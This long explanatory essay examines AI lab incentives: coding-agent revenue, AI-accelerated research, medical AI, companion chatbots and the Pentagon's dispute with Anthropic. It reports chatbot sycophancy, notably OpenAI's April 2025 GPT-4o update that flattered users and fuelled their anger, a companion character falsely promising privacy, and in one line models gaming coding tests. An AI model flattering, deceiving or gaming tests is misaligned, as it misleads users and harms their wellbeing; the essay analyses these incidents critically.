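*Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) cites Financial Times figures for total annualized revenue in July: $65 billion for Anthropic and just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Claude Code alone was therefore about 22% of Anthropic's revenue. Coding's full share must be larger, because other companies pay to use Claude in their own coding tools.

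Non-coding users of Anthropic's Claude Enterprise product spend less than $75 a month on average, according to the company's share filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, a client with a thousand such employees pays less than $900,000 a year. Programmers, by contrast, use AI heavily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

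OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence that revenue attracts effort. It already had the best-known chatbot, but in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion passed OpenAI's $6.7 billion, the first time Anthropic had led, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). In July, OpenAI turned the desktop app for Codex, its coding agent, into the new ChatGPT desktop app. In November it was promoting Codex to win business clients from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). Codex had 5 million weekly users in June, according to OpenAI's own *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By October, Codex and a related product, ChatGPT for Work, together had more than 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

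Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that labs also use revenue to buy more compute, which lets them build better models that sell more. Todd's figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, show frontier labs' revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate at the time of writing in 2026. If coding brings in the revenue, a lab that neglects coding will soon have less compute for its other work.

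### Why code is easy to train on

Labs also have a technical reason to begin with code. To train a model by reinforcement learning, a lab can give it a programming task that comes with tests and let it write, say, 100 solutions. A computer runs the tests on each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make it more likely to write solutions like those that passed. The cycle can take minutes and needs no human grader. Programmers have also put enormous amounts of code on the internet, much of it with tests and a record of how they fixed mistakes.

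Medical AI is harder to develop than coding agents. A hospital might wait five years to find out whether a cancer treatment worked, and even then the patient might have recovered without it. Nobody can try 100 treatments on one patient to see which is best, and a wrong answer can kill someone. Hospitals also keep their records private and in different formats.

Automatic tests are flawed too, because a model can learn to pass them without writing good code. But they give labs something to optimise, and customers can check the product in much the same way. In discussing sales, DoNews says that programmers can tell more easily than other office workers whether an agent has finished the job, because they have clear tasks and test results.

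### AI that speeds up AI research

A third reason, particular to AI labs, is that a better coding agent helps a lab build its next model, because much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, describes a progression from engineers who wrote everything themselves, through chatbots that supplied short snippets, to agents that work for hours and give tasks to other agents. The last stage, which Anthropic says it has not reached, is a model that designs and trains its successor. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter by 2026 as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't always mean more progress.

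OpenAI is also explicit about its goal, which is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". If an automated researcher works, it will be worth far more to OpenAI than what customers pay for Codex, because it could also put the company ahead in every other market. In the race models, this corresponds to a higher value for arriving first.

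There is now outside evidence that the acceleration is real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model access.

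The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The difference could mean that the index understated the performance of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

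METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were also improving quickly at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

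Readers can't check most of the case for METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A nonprofit lab might have kept the same details secret, so the redactions are weak evidence about motive. METR could still publish a judgement that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low.

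### Money or technology

Profit and technical convenience would each explain why labs put coding first, so that choice doesn't show which one motivated them. Work that offers only one of these advantages is more useful evidence.

Labs have trained models on mathematics for years because answers are easy to check, although it has few paying customers. A simple profit explanation doesn't predict this, though mathematical training may also improve models that sell. Employers spend far more on ordinary office work than on programming, but its results are hard to check automatically, and labs came to it later. In June 2026, office workers other than developers made up about 20% of Codex's users, but their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. This order suggests that labs began with what was technically feasible and are now expanding into other work for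 the revenue.

Money better explains the scale of the work on coding agents. A public laboratory with the same knowledge would probably have trained its models on code too, because code is the cheapest way to teach a model to reason through a long task. But without customers, it would have had far less compute and less reason to turn a research method into a product that people use for 20 hours a week.

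Neither explanation fully accounts for the wish for faster research. A lab might want it to beat its rivals, or to cure diseases sooner, as Anthropic says it hopes to. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's share filing emphasizes AI-built AI, which at least shows how the company presents the idea to investors. Willison relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. If labs continue to build stronger models than most customers want to pay for, they are probably not doing so only to sell them.

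### AlphaFold, free and then less free

The best-known medical success of a frontier lab, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, wasn't a product for paying customers. The program predicts the shapes that proteins fold into, which help determine what the proteins do and which drugs can act on them. Biologists may need months or years to find one shape by experiment. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many of them almost as accurately as experiments do. Google DeepMind published the code in 2021, and by 2022 it and a European public research institute had put more than 200 million predicted structures online, free for anyone to use.

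Google funded the research behind AlphaFold 2, mostly from its advertising revenue, while taxpayers and charities paid for much of the data it learned from. AlphaFold 2 trained on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists around the world had worked out and deposited in a public archive over five decades. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. The structures also gave DeepMind a clear way to check its answers, as tests do for code, which is a large part of why it chose the problem.

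A company seeking only profit would have tried to charge at least drug companies for the predictions. Google gained prestige and an advantage in recruiting, and it may have given up little revenue, because developing a drug takes much more than knowing a protein's shape. But DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had wanted to use AI for science long before DeepMind had any products, and the free release is easier to explain if his wishes influenced the decision.

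Google shared less of its work when the technology became more useful for developing drugs. Its parent, Alphabet, founded a drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021, with Hassabis in charge. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $82.5 million up front and almost $3 billion more if the research succeeded. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic announced that May, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. The companies published the paper without the code, and offered a website that limited how many predictions a scientist could make and banned commercial use. After many scientists protested, they released the code in November 2024, but let only academics use the trained model, and only for noncommercial work.

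The comparison isn't perfect, since rivals had also become stronger by 2024. But the people and the parent company were largely the same, and the main change was how much of the benefit Google could hope to keep. A company that has to pay for drug trials also has a legitimate argument for secrecy, because it needs to earn that money back.

Without Google, scientists would probably have built something like AlphaFold 2 later. In 2021, a University of Washington group using public and charitable money produced a program nearly as accurate, within about eight months of DeepMind's first results. The group knew roughly what DeepMind had done, so the delay without Google would have been longer than eight months.

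### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Medicine is also a lucrative market, and the large AI companies are entering it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of a system called MAI-DxO, which tries to diagnose patients step by step. It starts with a short case description and must ask questions or order tests to get more information. Several copies of a language model play different doctors on a panel, who propose diagnoses, challenge one another, and weigh the cost of each test against what it might reveal.

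Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General doctors without reference materials got 22%, and doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches got 36%. On more ordinary cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

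These are large differences, but hospitals rarely ask a generalist to solve such cases alone. Specialists or teams usually handle them, as TechCrunch pointed out and 박 reports. The cases were also written records with known answers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish that patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that could show whether they do.

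Microsoft paid for the work and can hope to profit from it. In *Our values in operation*, Microsoft AI says it expects a healthcare model it is building with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to improve its product Copilot Health. Diagnosis in wealthy countries has many potential buyers, and insurers or patients can pay for it. Profit and wellbeing largely align here, provided the system works outside a simulation. Microsoft is also letting researchers use its evaluation code, so they can test competing systems.

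### Antibiotics, where the market is weak

Drug-resistant bacteria directly caused more than a million deaths in 2021. The world needs new antibiotics, but they make poor investments. Patients take them for only a week or two, and old ones are cheap. Doctors also rightly keep a new one in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, and they may prescribe less of it the better it is. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018, sold less than $1 million of it that year, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

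AI can help find drug candidates. In 2020, James Collins, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at MIT trained a small neural network on their laboratory tests of whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped a common bacterium from growing. They then used the network to search a library of about 6,000 compounds, most of which other researchers had developed as drugs. It picked out a failed diabetes treatment, which the team named halicin. Halicin killed many resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cured infections in mice.

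Charities, universities and public agencies paid for the halicin research; no frontier lab did. One of the agencies was the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to protect Americans from biological weapons. In this case, a government seeking strategic advantage helped pay for medical research that the market neglected. But halicin hasn't become a medicine. In 2024, an American government health agency promised up to $27 million to a related project, in which researchers use AI to design antibiotics and a nonprofit develops them.

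England has tried changing the private return. Since 2022, its health service has paid a fixed yearly fee for certain antibiotics, however few doses doctors use. It started with two drugs, at up to £10 million a year each. This works like the prize for project B. But England is a small part of the world market, so a company would need similar offers from several larger countries to cover its costs.

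### How much spills over

The best reply to complaints that labs put coding agents ahead of medical AI is that revenue from coding agents may help fund medical work. General models that labs build for programmers and office workers can also read scans, search the scientific literature or design experiments. A lab that chases revenue may therefore do more for medicine than a lab with a small budget that sets out to help patients.

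Microsoft's own research gives a rough measure of this. *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the company tested an earlier version of its system with general models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint on that version by Harsha Nori and colleagues, also reports how general models did on the cases alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) solved 49% of the journal cases, and its o3 (2025) solved 79%. Adding Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors to o3 raised this to 85.5% at most. General progress between the two models therefore added about 30 percentage points, and the specifically medical work added about 7.

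The panel was more useful for saving money. When set to spend less, it solved 80% of cases with about $2,400 of tests per case, while o3 alone ordered about $7,850 worth. Building it took someone who wanted diagnosis to be both cheap and careful, and a lab interested only in programmers would not have built it.

AlphaFold and halicin fit the reply less well. AlphaFold is a specialised program trained on biological data, halicin was found with another, and neither needed a chatbot or a coding agent. AlphaFold depended on profits from elsewhere in Google, but Google's managers chose to spend the money on it, and many projects that help nobody also depend on such profits. Coding agents now help scientists write software for projects like AlphaFold, which is a benefit, though nobody seems to have measured how much sooner treatments reach patients as a result.

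General models help less as work moves away from text and code. METR's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. A model can generate a thousand candidate antibiotics in an afternoon, but someone still has to make them, test them for toxicity, recruit patients for trials and keep a factory open for a drug that doctors seldom use. Generating candidates more easily raises the return on that work a little, but it doesn't change how much patients can pay or how soon a rival can copy the drug.

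A funder with a frontier lab's budget who cared only about health would probably still have built general models and trained them on code. It would then have differed from today's labs mainly by paying for trials, laboratory data that no customer has asked for, and guaranteed purchases of drugs like Achaogen's. These need much less compute than a frontier model, so governments and charities could pay for them without building one.

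## Companion chatbots, flattery and users' wellbeing

Someone who asks a chatbot for marriage advice can tell at once whether the answer was pleasant but may not learn for years whether it was good, whereas a programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works. Companies that sell conversation therefore know a lot about what users like but very little about how their lives go afterwards. This problem is most serious for companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, though many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way.

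### How approval shapes a chatbot

A lab begins with a model that has learned to continue text, then adjusts it with human feedback in roughly four steps.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, or users click thumbs up or thumbs down.
2. The lab trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).
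3. The lab trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, as it does for code, but with the reward model's scores in place of test results.
4. The lab gives competing versions to small groups of real users and compares their ratings and how often they come back. Engineers call this A/B testing. Managers then decide which version to release.

The third step can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the formula gives that answer a score about 0.41 higher. The chatbot then scores best by flattering every time, so training pushes it that way. Labs usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens this push but doesn't reverse it.

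The first step doesn't measure wellbeing. A rating records how an answer seemed when someone read it, and nobody asks a month later whether it helped. The return rate in the fourth step covers a longer period and would show if people soon found a chatbot useless. But a user who comes back every night because he has stopped seeing his friends also counts as a success. A lab could follow some users for months and train on how they were doing, though the results would arrive slowly and be hard to trace to any one conversation.

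### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was so sycophantic, meaning eager to agree and flatter, that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

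OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful when tested separately. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone intending to build a flattering chatbot. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.2 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

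Some staff noticed the problem before the release. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Of the many candidate versions engineers had prepared, one known internally as HH did best in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and staff opened a discussion channel about its flattery.

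OpenAI's own account is largely the same. The update did well on its automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Managers had to choose between those results and the testers' less favorable impressions, and they released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI now says this was "the wrong call". Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

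Complaints began as soon as everyone had the update. One user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

A developer with no interest in revenue could have made the same training mistake, because users' clicks are an easy way to find bad answers. The release decision is better evidence of commercial influence. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023. He said some colleagues objected because they had judged their work by whether the research was impressive. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. A public laboratory would have had less reason to prefer that measure to its own staff's judgement, though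 neither account suggests that managers expected the update to hurt anyone.

### Usage targets after the reversal

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company promised to treat personality problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

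In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who had access to the message. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to The Decoder, OpenAI set such goals because it needed revenue growth to justify a valuation of about $500 billion.

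That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Customers could now choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, and he planned to let adults have erotic conversations with it.

This is fairly strong evidence that usage targets influenced the product after OpenAI knew the risks. It doesn't show that OpenAI went back to its old training methods, and GPT-5 itself stayed in use. A company can also gain 5% more users with better search or cheaper plans, and choosing a warm tone is different from training a model to agree with everything.

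### What flattering answers do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. They first gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The forum's verdict isn't always right, but an honest friend would be most likely to object in cases like these.

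In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference to either result, so labelling replies as AI-generated probably wouldn't help.

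People also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again, according to an earlier version of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They seemed to find both kinds of chatbot equally objective, since they used words such as "fair" and "unbiased" at similar rates for each.

But the live experiment had no neutral adviser. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the gap may therefore come from the harsh version making people doubt themselves, including some who may have been right about their conflict. The researchers also measured intentions after one conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

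Encouragingly, flattery scored only 9% higher on quality than outright condemnation, so a tactful chatbot that sometimes disagreed might lose very few customers.

The tests of the 11 models are also evidence against blaming flattery on business models alone. Seven of them, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Qwen, were open-weight models that anyone can download. A developer earns nothing from a downloaded copy, however long its user talks to it. Training on approval seems to produce flattery in models from many different developers, and experts told Fortune (2025) that fixing it would take substantial changes to how labs train models. Revenue is more relevant to how hard a company tries to remove flattery.

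### Loneliness and dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied loneliness and dependence in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* by asking 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Seven of the researchers were at MIT and four at OpenAI.

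People used the expressive voice longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same time on it. The differences in loneliness were tiny, a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Because the comparison is between people with equal usage, it would also miss any harm a voice causes by making people talk longer.

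Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But they chose to spend that extra time, and people may turn to a chatbot more when their month is going badly, which would produce the same pattern. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial is a poor guide to people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

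*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The result held when the researchers excluded the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. However, almost two thirds of the original group never answered the second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, which works only if they correctly modelled who drops out. They also didn't assign anyone to use the app, so isolation may have caused some of the use.

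Other researchers have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief lasted in studies of up to a week, and seemed to come from users feeling heard. In another study, students assigned a wellness companion for six weeks reported better general wellbeing than students without it. But when people texted daily with either a chatbot or a randomly chosen peer, texting the peer reduced loneliness more, though the peers had an advantage because they had met their partners briefly beforehand.

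These findings are compatible, because a chatbot may ease a user's loneliness tonight but, over a year, make them less inclined to call anyone. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes research in which companions help isolated people, while heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, especially among those who have little of it. So the people with the most to gain may also face the greatest risk, and a company can't tell from the number of returning users whether its chatbot is helping them or displacing their human contact.

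### Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021 to let people create characters and talk to them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions characters such as video-game heroes and imitations of celebrities like Elon Musk. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Fang and colleagues cite estimates that Character.AI handled 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume, and that people spent about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

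Many of those people were children. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that the product exploited children's difficulty in telling real friends from artificial ones, and lacked effective age checks, parental controls and adequate filters for violent or sexual content. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes tests by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay private, although the company kept the conversations.

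Megan Garcia brought the first lawsuit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her son had panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm after months of conversations that included sexual exploitation. Neither account by itself proves that the chatbot caused the harm, since troubled children may seek out such apps. Character.AI also argued in its defence that its users have a constitutional right to receive what a chatbot produces, and in June 2025 it asked to appeal a ruling on the question, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

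In October 2025, with more lawsuits pending and lawmakers pressing it, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month and limit them to two hours a day until then. Tom Jones describes how some who lost access reacted in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Garcia called the age checks meaningless unless the company explained how they would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, the first state to do so over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

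Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The court papers, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), attribute the filing to high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, puts more weight on the costs and says the company made its product worse for users and still lost a lot of cash.

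Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the Character.ai app, its models and its brand with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part of the winning bid is $24.7 million and that the platform has 21 million accounts, which works out at about $1.18 an account. A judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

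The price suggests that users' time is worth little to a company that can't charge enough for it. Every message uses compute, so a companion app's costs rise as people spend more hours on it. Lawsuits and the loss of teenage users also hurt Character.AI, and no public figures separate the effects of these causes. An app with the same audience and cheaper models might have survived.

Bankruptcy has also made users' conversations an asset to be sold. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on users' data, and that the draft sale contract included none of them. The company says that it is selling a working service, not a database, and that the buyer will receive no data from accounts of users under 18, but the buyer will receive adults' chats. People with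 unsettled claims may have to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors, a small example of how limits on liability weaken a company's reasons to prevent harm.

### Meta's $17 billion settlement

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to almost every American state. The case was about Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. Meta settled during the trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, and a judge still had to approve the terms.

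The settlement directly regulates design for engagement. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., no notifications during school hours and no like counts. Only a parent can lift the first two restrictions. An independent auditor will check compliance. James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Smalley (2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*) that the rules "are designed to reduce engagement".

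The settlement's usage limits may cost Meta more than the payments do. At $1.7 billion a year, the payments are less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue, which Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts at $201 billion. By Meta's account, the states receive about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay the same amount. The daily limit also falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta is concerned about the problem described in race models, where a company that restrains itself alone may lose its users to a rival.

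A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The law doesn't limit how companies may use people's approval to train their models.

### Subscriptions, advertising and reputation

Defenders of chatbot companies can point out that many earn their money from subscriptions, which give them more reason to be useful than to hold users' attention. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company 1 cent. Someone who sends 300 messages brings in $17 after costs, while someone who sends 1,500 brings in only $5. The company would prefer the first user, as long as that user keeps subscribing.

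Advertising reverses this. If each message brings in 2 cents of advertising and costs 1 cent, the light user is worth $3 and the heavy user $15. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans in the United States. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot free of ads. No good before-and-after evidence yet shows whether advertising has changed how ChatGPT talks. If OpenAI trains one model for everyone, any change it made to please advertisers would reach subscribers too.

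Even without advertising, subscribers may keep paying because they are attached to a chatbot, not because it helps them. Replika, an older companion app, began charging for erotic messages around 2020. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. People in that position are unlikely to cancel. OpenAI set its goal for daily users in October 2025, before it had any advertisements, so subscriptions and the wish to impress investors were enough to make the company care about usage.

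Reputational pressure worked quickly against HH, but only because ordinary users noticed the flattery and found it irritating. OpenAI restored GG, which Altman himself described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and GG or something close to it remained the default until August. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such harm may not prompt the same complaints, because users who believe that a chatbot has revealed a great truth to them don't object to its tone.

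OpenAI then started to measure some of this harm. From a sample of conversations, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though the figures don't show how many were ill before they started using ChatGPT. Psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but it still missed patterns that built up over long conversations.

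GPT-5 appeared a few weeks before the first family sued OpenAI over a suicide, so lawsuits can't explain all of the improvement. Bad publicity and staff who cared about the problem probably contributed. Character.AI, by contrast, continued to give children access for a year after the first lawsuit, and removed it only when legal and political pressure had grown much stronger.

### Harm that nobody counts

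Complaints, lawsuits and counts of people in crisis can reveal severe or obvious harm, but they would miss a small loss spread over many people. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users spent one fewer evening a month with friends, that would be 8 million evenings lost each month, and no company's data would show a problem. If a chatbot's flattery keeps a user from apologizing after a quarrel, the company also doesn't hear from the other person, who never used the chatbot. That person's loss is an externality, and even perfectly informed users might not demand a chatbot that prevented it.

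A developer whose income depended on its users' wellbeing would have to measure it. It might give a companion chatbot to some people and not others, follow both groups for a year, and also interview their friends and families. Such a trial would be slow but not expensive by the industry's standards. OpenAI and MIT paid each participant in their 2025 trial $100, or about $98,000 in total, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Paying 10,000 people $1,000 each for a year would cost $10 million, far less than a frontier lab spends on compute in a week. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of such trials. A company that ran one might have to respond to the results in ways that reduced usage, whereas a health service or charity could fund the same trial and lose nothing if the results were bad.

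## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments influence AI labs partly as their customers. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company from military work as a risk to national security. The two sides have been in court since March, and their filings show in unusual detail what each wanted and did.

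### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for the military, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see what the military did with Claude. The Pentagon raised no security concerns about the limits at the time, and gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

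In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to military staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account the government doesn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national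 defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that the military can't do without it.

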